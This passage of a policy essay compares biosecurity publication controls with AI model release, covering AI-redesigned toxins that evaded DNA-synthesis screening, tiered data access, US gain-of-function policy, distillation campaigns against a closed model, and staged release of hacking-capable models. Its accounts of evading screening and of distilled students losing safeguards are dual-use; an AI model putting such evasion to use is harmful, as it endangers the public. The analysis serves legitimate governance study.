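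The researchers borrowed a procedure from computer security, in which people who find a software flaw keep it secret until the developer has fixed it. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked confidentially with companies, biosecurity groups and policymakers for ten months. They told the wider DNA synthesis industry in about July 2024, when updated software was ready, and released a first version of the paper that December. *Science* published the full study on 2 October 2025. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the original software had missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences, and that each updated version missed only a few percent.

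The team had to decide whom to tell during those ten months. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that the team gained little by keeping out anyone who had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because such a person was already close to the problem.

In a Microsoft podcast, Wittmann says that the main screening companies fixed the first flaw within a week or two, and that the team wrote its first paper within a month. But the team then spent between a year and a half and two years deciding how to release the information. Some advisers told the team never to share this sort of material, while others said nobody could build defences without it. The team withheld some details from the version it sent to *Science*, and the reviewers asked to see them.

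### What the team withheld, and who can see it

The published paper explains the flaw, the general approach and the results. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, says on the podcast that the team asked of each remaining item whether publishing it would make a harmful project easier than it already was. This is the same reasoning as a marginal-risk assessment. It led the team to publish more than it had in the 2024 version, and to divide what it still withheld into three tiers:

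| Tier | Contents | Why the team withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The redesigned protein sequences | They would save someone the work of producing them |
| 2 | The sequences, with a record of which ones the software caught | They would also show which ones had escaped |
| 3 | The computer code that produced the sequences | It would let someone repeat the whole process easily |

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, holds this material. It began work in 2024 and also provides free software for screening DNA orders, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

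A researcher who wants access goes through these steps:

1. The researcher tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
3. If it approves, the researcher signs an agreement suited to the tier, which includes a promise not to pass the material on.
4. If it refuses, IBBIS sends the reasons, and the researcher can reply.

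Alexanian says the reviewers look mainly for reasons to exclude someone, and that a scientist at a recognisable institution with a relevant project shouldn't find it hard to get in. People without an institution can explain why. The team based these checks on those DNA companies already use for their customers.

A restriction on publication tends to become either permanent or useless if nobody is responsible for it and it has no end date. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment so that the scheme doesn't depend on a new grant every few years. The arrangement also allows IBBIS to make material public when the danger has passed, and names other trusted organisations to take over if IBBIS closes.

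Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally approved tiered access for handling dangerous information. The same team used tiered access again in July 2026 for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), withholding their supplementary data and directing requests to IBBIS.

### How well tiered access works

Delaying publication is much more useful when someone can fix the problem in the meantime. Here the delay let companies update their software before the public learned of the flaw, whereas nobody could have fixed the world's vulnerability to flu in the months that the H5N1 dispute lasted.

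The protection is weaker after publication. The team built its method from freely available tools, so a capable person could recreate much of the withheld material. Tiered access therefore mainly hinders people who lack the skill or patience to do so. They may be the right group to worry about, since a highly skilled attacker wouldn't have needed the paper.

IBBIS also can't take back files it has shared. An approved researcher could break the agreement or lose them to a hacker. The agreement gives IBBIS grounds to complain and perhaps to sue, but the number of approved copies will keep growing. This is a good reason to keep the most sensitive tier small.

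The scheme is fairly independent, but not completely. Microsoft doesn't decide who gets access, but it helped design the rules and paid for the scheme, and Alexanian is both an author of the paper and the technical lead at IBBIS. The reviewers would be easier to judge if IBBIS regularly published how many requests it received, how many it refused and how long each one took. Approving everybody would offer little protection, and taking six months to answer would delay the people building defences.

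*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes two proposals for extending this approach, one to new data on viruses and one to biological AI tools. Controlling data may matter more now that experiments have shown that people can reverse data filtering in protein models with few resources. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends stricter checks for riskier tools, along with efforts to keep access fair. Fairness is difficult to achieve because checks based on a person's institution favour scientists at well-known universities in rich countries.

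### Results compared

| Case | Time gained | What still became public | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers | Up to four and a half and six months | The general finding at once, the details later | A year's pause in related work |
| Botulinum toxin | A little over a year | The toxin's existence at once, the sequence later | Few outsiders could check the antitoxin claim |
| Horsepox | No planned delay | The full paper | Little, beyond the search for a journal |
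| AI-designed proteins | About a year before the first public version, with some details still restricted | The flaw, the general method and the results | Long deliberation, and an application for the rest |

No discovery in these cases stayed secret for long. The restrictions on the toxin and the redesigned proteins had the best results. Both were narrow, and the reason for each could expire. The authors withheld particular files and published the rest, so other scientists could still learn from the paper and challenge it.

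### The case against restriction

Repeating an experiment takes skill, money and time, even when its result is known. Alexanian's team withheld its sequences because a finished set would save somebody that effort. Some critics object that restriction doesn't work, because a determined scientist can repeat a known experiment anyway. Their argument is weak as a general rule, but it was strong in the H5N1 dispute, where the techniques were familiar.

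A more serious objection is that withholding a detail from everyone hurts defenders more than attackers, because there are many honest flu researchers and very few people who want to start a pandemic. Supporters of restriction reply that one misuse could kill millions, which could outweigh a small delay to thousands of projects. The answer depends on how much the detail would help an attacker and how much it would help everybody else. Nobody knows either quantity well, and the majority and minority on NSABB disagreed about both.

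Tiered access partly answers the objection by giving the details to defenders but not the public. It works best when the defenders are easy to identify. A few dozen companies and software makers needed the redesigned proteins, and Microsoft could contact them through an industry group with over 40 members. Those who might need to recognise a dangerous flu strain include veterinarians, hospital laboratories and health ministries all over the world, so sharing the details with all of them would hardly restrict access.

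Slow approval can also do harm in an emergency. During an outbreak, scientists want to compare virus data within days, and *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* notes that controls on new data conflict with this. A scheme could set a deadline for urgent requests or lift its controls during an outbreak, but someone would have to plan this in advance.

### Reviewing research before it begins

The US government released its first policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012, the day NSABB met to reconsider the H5N1 papers. It required agencies that fund biology to check their projects for certain risky experiments on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. If they found one, they could ask for changes or, as a last resort, withdraw funding.

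Unlike a journal, a funding agency can act before a dangerous result exists. A scientist who refuses the agency's conditions may be unable to do the experiment, but the agency can only control research that it funds.

The government extended the system in stages:

| Year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Federal agencies review the research they fund |
| 2014 | Universities and other institutions must also review their own projects |
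| 2017 | Departments get guidance on reviewing work that could create a potential pandemic pathogen, before they fund it |
| 2024 | A single policy combines these reviews and covers more pathogens |
| 2026 | A ban on federal funding for the most dangerous work replaces all of the earlier policies |

In October 2014, the government also stopped new funding for some experiments on flu and two other viruses while it decided on a policy. The pause lasted until December 2017, so it delayed legitimate research for much longer than any of the publication disputes did.

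The 2024 policy came out in May, partly in response to the COVID-19 pandemic and to concern about American-funded research on bat viruses in Wuhan. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that it covered more experiments than before but was narrower than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) add that attempts to bring back extinct pathogens would get the closest scrutiny. This would have included work like the horsepox study if the government had funded it. They quote the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of the older rules, who gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public wouldn't get detailed information about risky projects.

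Institutions had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also told agencies to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful in certain ways. Experts quoted in an article from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health worried that the order's vague wording could stop studies with high benefits and little risk.

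The 120 days ended on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. Reason (2025) reported later that month that NIH still seemed to be funding some risky virus research. For over ten months after the deadline, scientists did not know exactly what the government intended to ban.

### The rules in late 2026

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and published on 28 July. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that officials will now consider the possible consequences of the research, whereas earlier policies relied heavily on lists of pathogens. The new policy can therefore cover research on unlisted pathogens, which closes the gap that horsepox exposed.

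Federal agencies can't fund research that makes a pathogen more dangerous in one of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. One of the seven is re-creating an extinct or eradicated pathogen. If a project only might have such an outcome, a single national body has to review it first. Agencies also can't fund biological research in countries of concern or by certain foreign institutions and individuals.

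The process for a borderline project goes roughly like this:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project might qualify and confirms the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution assess its risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is interested in funding the project, they write a full assessment and a plan to keep it from becoming dangerous.
4. The national body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
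5. If the work later seems to have crossed the line, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

The system relies heavily on scientists to assess their own projects honestly at the start, because most projects will never reach the national body. It can check up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists said there was no concern. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal biology funding for up to five years.

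The national body must also publish a yearly report on its recommendations, though it can leave out sensitive information. This requirement partly answers Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 policy, but he still has doubts. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive".

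The wording leaves a lot to judgement. A project "has the potential" for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would generally see a non-trivial chance of it. An outcome they would consider possible but highly unlikely does not count. Officials must also weigh any benefit to the development of medicines and vaccines. Two careful committees could easily reach different answers, just as the members of NSABB disagreed with each other in 2012.

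The American Society for Microbiology objects more strongly, warning in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that shutting down such broad categories of research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer laboratories and better training. Supporters can reply that the policy still allows work on essential medical defences, and that a safe laboratory does not prevent the misuse of published results. How much useful research is lost will depend on how the national body treats borderline cases.

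The changeover isn't finished. The government set deadlines of 18 October to create the national body and 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, which have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own committees. The 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous projects continues until agencies issue their guidance and the new reviews are in place. NIH is also rewriting its laboratory safety rules, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses to a draft until 19 October.

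### What the new rules leave to journals

Control over publication has changed little since 2003. The U.S. Government says journals "should consider" special review procedures for risky papers, but doesn't require them. It has more influence over authors, because scientists must accept a project's safety plan to get funding. That plan can include warning a journal before submission and limiting what information they share.

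The system still does not cover most privately funded work. Institutions that take federal money for biology must assess all their projects, including privately funded ones, but companies that take none are only encouraged to do so. An official working group will consider whether to go further.

The policy also exempts purely computational research, including the development of models and software, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A project loses the exemption when someone plans to make a dangerous organism designed by computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will monitor the use of AI in biology without banning it from hazardous projects.

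Microsoft's protein study began as computer work at a private company, so the new policy would probably not have required advance review. The researchers and the editors of *Science* would still have decided whether to keep the most sensitive files out of the paper.

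## Whether the biology precedents apply to model weights

Writers on AI have borrowed arguments from biology for years. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats the debate over making organisms more dangerous as a model for the discussion AI researchers should have about openness. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) points out that biotechnology already has procedures and institutions for deciding what to restrict.

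Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, take the comparison furthest. They rewrite NSABB's seven categories of worrying experiment for language models and conclude that research on powerful models should carry the same label. Some of the matches are strained, such as when a category about pathogens infecting new kinds of host becomes a point about cheap models reaching new kinds of user. Categories this loose would fit almost any powerful model, so a developer can't use them to decide which one to withhold. Grinbaum and Adomaitis mainly want the label to raise awareness, and say it needn't lead to a ban.

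Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against copying any single field's approach to disclosure. They found that AI researchers had taken most of their ideas from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders because someone can fix it within weeks. They recommend comparing what makes disclosure safe or dangerous in each field.

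| Feature | Dangerous biology paper | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone reverse the release? | No, once people have read it | No, once people have downloaded it |
| Can the developer or author remove only the dangerous part? | Often, by leaving out a sequence or method | Hardly at all after training, and only for some subjects before it |
| How many people can use it? | Mostly trained scientists with a laboratory | Anyone with a suitable computer, which for small distilled models means millions of people |
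| How soon can others reproduce it? | Within hours or years, depending on the work | Often within months, sometimes with help from distillation |
| Who can say no? | Funders, universities, journals and occasionally export officials | Mainly the developer |
| Is approved access workable? | Yes for a small file and a few readers, but not for flu surveillance worldwide | Yes while the developer keeps the weights, but not after it publishes them |

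### Lessons that carry over

Biology papers and model weights are most alike in that their release can't be undone, so anyone who wants to restrict either has to decide beforehand. This justifies careful checks before release, but it doesn't settle what the decision should be, because people lose the benefits of a model while they wait for it.

NSABB's plan to redact the H5N1 papers failed partly because nobody had a way to give the details to approved readers. AI companies, by contrast, can host a model and let people use it without giving them the weights, but this does little for researchers who study the model's internal workings. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement from health research that might help. Approved researchers bring their code to a secure computer system that holds the data, and take away only results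 that have passed a check. A developer could let outsiders experiment on weights in the same way. This would be expensive, and the paper notes that training large models inside such a system may require special computing clusters.

Bloomfield and colleagues also want scientists to classify dangerous pathogen data before they start collecting it. AI developers have a similar opportunity before pretraining, while they can still filter the data. A group making a distilled model has that opportunity when it chooses the teacher model, the student model and the training examples. But the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what the model will be able to do, whereas a flu researcher knows what an experiment is meant to produce. Early review therefore can't replace tests of the finished model. For AI-enabled biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends assessing the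 risks before the research begins and reviewing them throughout.

Biology's experience also suggests that authors shouldn't be the only judges of their own work. NIH has both funded American biology and written many of its safety rules, and it left much of the checking to committees at the scientists' own institutions. Bloomfield and colleagues would prefer a neutral arbiter, neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders, with a guaranteed deadline for each decision, a right of appeal, and rules that cover private companies. Decisions about open-weight models mostly lack these features. *Beyond the Binary* observes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, much as the horsepox authors could try another journal.

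Rules for AI could be clearer than those for biology. Grinbaum and Adomaitis complain that earlier guidance asked biologists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", a standard that is hard to apply in a laboratory. A published threshold based on test scores would be easier to apply, if the tests measured the right thing.

Biology's own controls on publication may be weaker than its famous cases suggest. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened 52,000 biology preprints (papers posted online before journal review) for *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, which they describe as the first systematic analysis of dual-use research on preprint servers. Until then, nobody had a good idea how much of that research was bypassing journal editors.

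### Where weights differ from papers

The scientists who found the new botulinum toxin could publish their paper and withhold one sequence. A model has no equivalent part to remove, because training spreads what the model learns across weights it also uses for everything else. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it. Filtering the training data is the closest thing to redaction, but it removed little of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

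A model can also answer follow-up questions. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication helps people most if they are skilled enough to apply it but not to have discovered it themselves. A model can explain terms and correct misunderstandings, so it should also help people who couldn't understand a paper on their own. This is probably the best argument for treating weights more cautiously than papers. The evidence is mixed. AI greatly improved novices' results on computer-based biology tasks but not in the largest laboratory trial.

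On the other hand, withholding a model deprives far more people of something useful. Redacting the H5N1 papers would have affected flu researchers and health officials, while a good open-weight model may have millions of users. *Beyond the Binary* finds few studies of these models' economic value, but cites a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy. Grinbaum and Adomaitis add that the benefits are hard to weigh because a general-purpose model has no specific purpose.

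Supporters of restriction can reply that hardly any of these users need help with virology. A commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that removing virology, or even all biology, from a small model's training data would cost its developer little, because customers prefer large models anyway. The commenter also thinks safety researchers have barely used R1's weights and mostly work with smaller models, including one of DeepSeek's students. This is one person's impression, and Casper and colleagues consider R1 more useful to research. But if the commenter is right, small filtered models could provide much of the research benefit of openness at lower risk. Filtering doesn't help with students built on existing models.

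Competition is another difference. A company that holds back a model may lose customers to a company that doesn't, whereas the flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 belonged to a small field that depended heavily on public funding. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that biology's rules rely on government funding, which most developers of large models don't need, and that rules in one country may not prevent misuse in another.

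Developers can argue that withholding a model is pointless because somebody else will soon publish a similar one. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside and ask what they would want the whole field to do. If every developer relied on it, the field would never agree on restraint, even where agreement was possible. But a company whose rivals have already published gains little from following Shevlane and Dafoe's rule alone, so their argument is more useful as a reason for shared standards than as advice to one developer.

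### Distillation as a way around restricted release

If IBBIS refuses someone access to a restricted file, that person can't reconstruct the file by asking questions about it. A company that hosts a closed model has a harder problem, because customers can save its answers, train a student model on them and publish the student's weights.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Rivals can apparently begin collecting training data from a model almost as soon as a company releases it.

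Distillation can also be much smaller and more open. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They turned these into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

An experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026) shows how much a student can learn from a closed model's written reasoning. The student was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the teachers were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

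| Training | School mathematics problems | Harder mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| A teacher's written reasoning | 52–55% | 12–16% |

Companies can show customers a summary instead of the full reasoning. Student models learned less from summaries but still improved, so summaries slow distillation without stopping it. On the harder problems, most of the improvement came from questions and answers alone, and the best student still failed more than 80% of the time, which shows the limits of distilling into a very small model.

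People disagree about how much open-weight developers depend on distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies called it the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reported. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, considers it a good way to start a model reasoning but far from the main cause of progress. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that it matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning, and that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher.

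Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation could cut the computing power a developer needs to get close to the frontier severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy, and Epoch calls its conclusion a weak guess. Still, the estimate fits the claims on both sides better than the idea that distillation explains everything or nothing.

This dispute is about general ability, while misuse may require only a narrow skill. Epoch thinks the savings can be much larger for narrow skills. However, DeepSeek's distilled models kept more of R1's mathematical ability than its scientific knowledge. The campaigns Anthropic describes mainly targeted reasoning, programming and software tool use, which are relevant to hacking. None of the targets it lists is biological.

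A closed teacher model that refuses dangerous biology questions gives a student model few answers to copy. Anthropic warns that students are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. A student can lack them even if it hasn't learned the dangerous material. Distillation could produce a student that has no more information about pathogens than before, but reasons better with what it has and refuses less.

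Epoch notes that a company could prevent further distillation by restricting its strongest model to internal use or selected customers. Ordinary users would then lose access too. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that abilities gained through distillation may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This may be true for a company that needs a steady supply of new answers from the stronger model, but a distilled model whose weights are already public retains its abilities.

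### What a delay is worth

If distillation or independent work eventually produces an open equivalent, restricting the original model only delays access. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that the delay affects only people who have no other route to a similar model. A well-funded attacker might steal the weights, distill the model or find a foreign substitute, while a volunteer who maintains important software might have to wait. The restriction could delay defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop.

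Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute from one moment to the next. The ability that an immediate release adds for a group, measured after *t* years, is then:

Added ability = usefulness × e^(−*t*/*T*)

Here *T* is the group's average wait for a substitute, and the exponential is the chance that the group still doesn't have one. Commey's starting values are 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. After one year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute, so if both groups found the model equally useful, releasing it would help defenders more.

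The calculation changes when it includes opportunistic attackers, who wouldn't steal or distill a model but might download one. They have almost no substitute, so a release gives them nearly the full benefit. Small distilled models are convenient for this group. Commey also counts the inability to recall the weights against release. Restriction, open release and two policies in between are each best under some assumptions, and the starting values are also assumed. Commey's model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for choosing a policy.

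One of the policies in between gives selected defenders early access and publishes the weights later. It provides a real head start only if the defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Under the same constant-chance assumption, the probability is:

P = *a* / (*a* + *b*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *b*) × *w*))

Here *a* is 1 divided by the defenders' average time to deploy their protection, *b* is 1 divided by the attackers' average wait, and *w* is the length of the early-access period, all in years. With Commey's figure for the attackers and some invented figures for the defenders, it gives:

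| Defenders' average time to deploy | Early access | Chance of a real head start |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 52% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 64% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 74% |

In this example, halving the time defenders need helps more than doubling their early access. Even unlimited early access would give the slower defenders only a 68% chance, because attackers might find a substitute first.

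Defenders also need something useful to do with the time. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software, where a fix is often easy and complete, with viruses that have resisted vaccine development for decades. Physical locks can be just as hard to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in many large buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace them. A few months' delay therefore usually helps defenders more against hacking than in biology, although the update to DNA-screening software was an exception.

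### Controlling materials instead of information

Someone with a dangerous biological design still has to make it. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026), which summarises a feature in *Nature*, describes turning a digital design into a working protein as the largest barrier. This suggests putting more effort into controlling DNA and equipment, and less into controlling models.

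The case for screening DNA orders is strong. A screening company can stop a dangerous order whether the customer got the idea from a closed model, an altered open-weight model or a textbook, and no matter how many copies of a model exist. It can also update its software when it discovers a weakness, whereas a developer can't update copies of model weights that others have already downloaded.

But screening is getting harder. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) reports that companies are making more DNA and delivering it faster. AI-designed sequences may also look less like the known proteins that screening software compares them with. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that governments need to oversee benchtop machines, which let laboratories make DNA themselves. Supporters can reply that these problems are fixable, pointing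 out that the companies updated their software to catch the proteins redesigned at Microsoft.

Voluntary promises leave another gap, because anyone planning to misuse DNA would be unlikely to sign one. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) welcomes a pledge by developers of biological AI models to buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders, but considers such agreements insufficient by themselves.

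New data is another input that governments could control. Experiments on dangerous pathogens are costly and require expertise, so Bloomfield and colleagues think restricting the results may be easier than restricting AI. They argue this could make open models safer to release, because people would lack the data needed to retrain them for harm. They would leave most biological data open and lift the restrictions for pathogens causing a major outbreak. The proposal covers only newly created data, so it wouldn't affect what people can already download.

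General preparedness also helps against natural outbreaks. Researchers cited by Rosetta Commons argue that biological AI tools benefit defence overall, because they can speed up the development of antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments. That is a good reason to give defenders access, but they still need time to test and manufacture what they design, and attackers don't have to meet the safety standards for a medicine.

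*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) combines the two approaches, recommending supplier screening, checks on who uses powerful systems, and limits on releasing exceptionally dangerous procedures. It also warns that too much secrecy could obstruct public health work and independent safety research. Combining the measures makes sense because they fail in different ways. A supplier may still refuse an order from an attacker who has removed a model's safeguards, and finding a careless supplier may not help an attacker who lacks a workable plan.

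Controls on materials, such as DNA screening, don't prevent fraud or most hacking, because an attacker with a laptop and a downloaded model doesn't need a laboratory supplier. The closest substitute against these attacks is secure software, which defenders have to install on millions of separate computers.

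## Staged and restricted release of AI models

Controls on laboratory materials can't prevent most hacking, so limiting that risk depends heavily on how developers release their models. A developer can keep a model private, publish its weights, or choose one of several options in between, and can widen access in stages. Wider access usually makes it harder for the developer to notice misuse or correct a mistake.

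### What the developer keeps at each step

| Release option | What the developer can detect | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for vetted partners | Every request, and who sent it | The model and all its safeguards | Access, at once |
| Hosted access for the public | Every request, but often not its purpose | The model and all its safeguards | Accounts, though banned users may return |
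| Hosted fine-tuning | Requests, and the data customers train on | The model, its safeguards and the rules for training | Access, including to the altered models |
| Supervised access to the weights | What approved researchers do in a controlled setting | Which experiments it allows | Access, unless someone has copied the weights |
| Gated download | Who downloaded the model | Only the version it offers from then on | Future downloads, and perhaps a licence |
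| Public weights | Download counts, and altered versions that people share | Only the version it offers from then on | Its own download page |

Hosted fine-tuning is the least familiar of these stages. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes a service in which customers train a model on their own data while the company keeps the weights. The company thinks this provides most of the benefits of openness, but accepts that customers could do more harm this way than with ordinary hosted access. It sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage.

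Among forms of restricted release, a gated download gives the developer the least control, because the developer depends on every approved person to keep the files private. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later.

Earlier stages aren't completely reversible either, because banning a customer doesn't remove a student that the customer has already distilled from a hosted model.

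The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer who has published a harmful model can still slow its spread by stopping downloads, and can make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Offering a replacement should work well with people who want a good model, but someone who chose the old version because it lacked safeguards has no reason to switch.

### GPT-2

OpenAI made the first well-known staged release of a language model in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

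Two graduate students had already trained and published a copy of the full-size model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. The delay gave researchers six to nine months to study the smaller versions, but OpenAI lost control over the full-size one before releasing it.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version, on the assumption that smaller models are safer. Distillation has weakened that assumption because a small distilled model can now outperform much larger models from a year or two earlier.

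### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement came from post-training. On a test of finding known flaws, the score rose from 77.2% to 84.5%, slightly above the 83.6% of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. The score rose more on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, from 24.4% to 54.4%. On that test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32.2%.

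The model card calls these abilities "emergent" and says they developed faster than Z.ai expected. They weren't a complete surprise, since the company had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, according to Axios. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Z.ai intended to make the model better at finding flaws, but that its ability to exploit them improved more than planned.

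Accounts differ on who could use the model first. Tse and colleagues, whose team included Z.ai staff, write that vetted security partners evaluated it in controlled settings before wider access. But SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported on launch day that it was already available to subscribers of Z.ai's coding service, which cost from $18 a month. Perhaps the partners first tested it before the launch, or had access with fewer restrictions. After 14 August, the delay kept the weights from the public, but subscribers could still use the model.

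Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, dates the release of the weights to 28 August. The Italian technology company noze, in an article also titled *GLM-5.3*, says they arrived on 25 August, three days early.

The licence lets almost anyone use, change and sell the model. But a company that rents out access to models must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review involves. noze notes that this condition doesn't cover finished products with the model built into particular features, or services that only pass requests on to another host.

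This condition could improve safety a little, because the largest hosting companies serve many customers and could monitor them. It does nothing about people who run the model themselves. It also gives Z.ai some power over much larger competitors, so safety may not be its only purpose.

Z.ai also published GLM-5.3-Flash, which has less than half as many parameters as the full model, under a standard licence without the condition. By 2 September, noze had counted 441,348 downloads of Flash, nearly five times the full model's 94,403. Flash was probably more popular because it is cheaper to run.

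### What could two weeks achieve?

In two weeks, a company can repeat a set of capability tests, let partners look for problems and watch how paying customers use the model. It can also add refusal training, though this would mostly protect users who never try to remove it. Filtering the pretraining data and training a new model would take much longer.

Z.ai may not have changed the model during the delay. The model card released with the weights lists the same hacking scores that Z.ai reported at launch, and it doesn't describe any changes made since. Z.ai may have added refusals without repeating the capability tests, or it may have decided that no change was needed. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. Moonshot disclosed more two months later, when it published Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores with and without the hacking material it had removed.

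Defenders could also use the time. According to baeke.info (2026), Z.ai and Chinese security teams had used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. At launch, 53 were public and the other 2,383 were under embargo to give developers time to fix them. Anyone running the downloaded model on the same software might find many of the same flaws. Developers would have been very unlikely to fix over 2,000 flaws and get users to install the fixes within two weeks.

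Commey's formula for the chance of a real head start gives a rough idea of how much difference two weeks makes. With the same figure for the attackers, an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute, the results are:

| Defenders' average time to deploy protection | Chance of a real head start |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 62% |
| 1 month | 36% |
| 3 months | 14% |
| 6 months | 7% |

These figures probably overstate the benefit of the delay, since they assume that attackers have no access to the model during that time, but anyone could subscribe. Z.ai could at least monitor its subscribers and ban those who misused the model.

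The two-week delay therefore probably produced mainly information. Information can justify a release only if a bad result could have stopped it. Z.ai announced the release date before the evaluation was complete and doesn't seem to have said which results would have changed its plans. The delay would have been a real check if Z.ai had named a score that would have kept the weights private.

Three days after the launch, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which competes with Z.ai, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replies that the threat may be smaller than such warnings suggest, because Kimi K3 never gained full control in British and American tests on 41 software flaws. But Kimi K3 was much worse than GLM-5.3 at building attacks, so its failures are weak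 evidence about GLM-5.3.

Cornelißen thinks the hardware is a more effective barrier than the delay. Even the most compressed copy of GLM-5.3 takes up 217 gigabytes, and a moderately compressed one would barely fit on a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000. Someone who can afford that could have paid for a subscription to a closed model instead. The weights mainly give the attacker freedom from bans and monitoring, which matters most for a long attack that a hosting company might otherwise notice.

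### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

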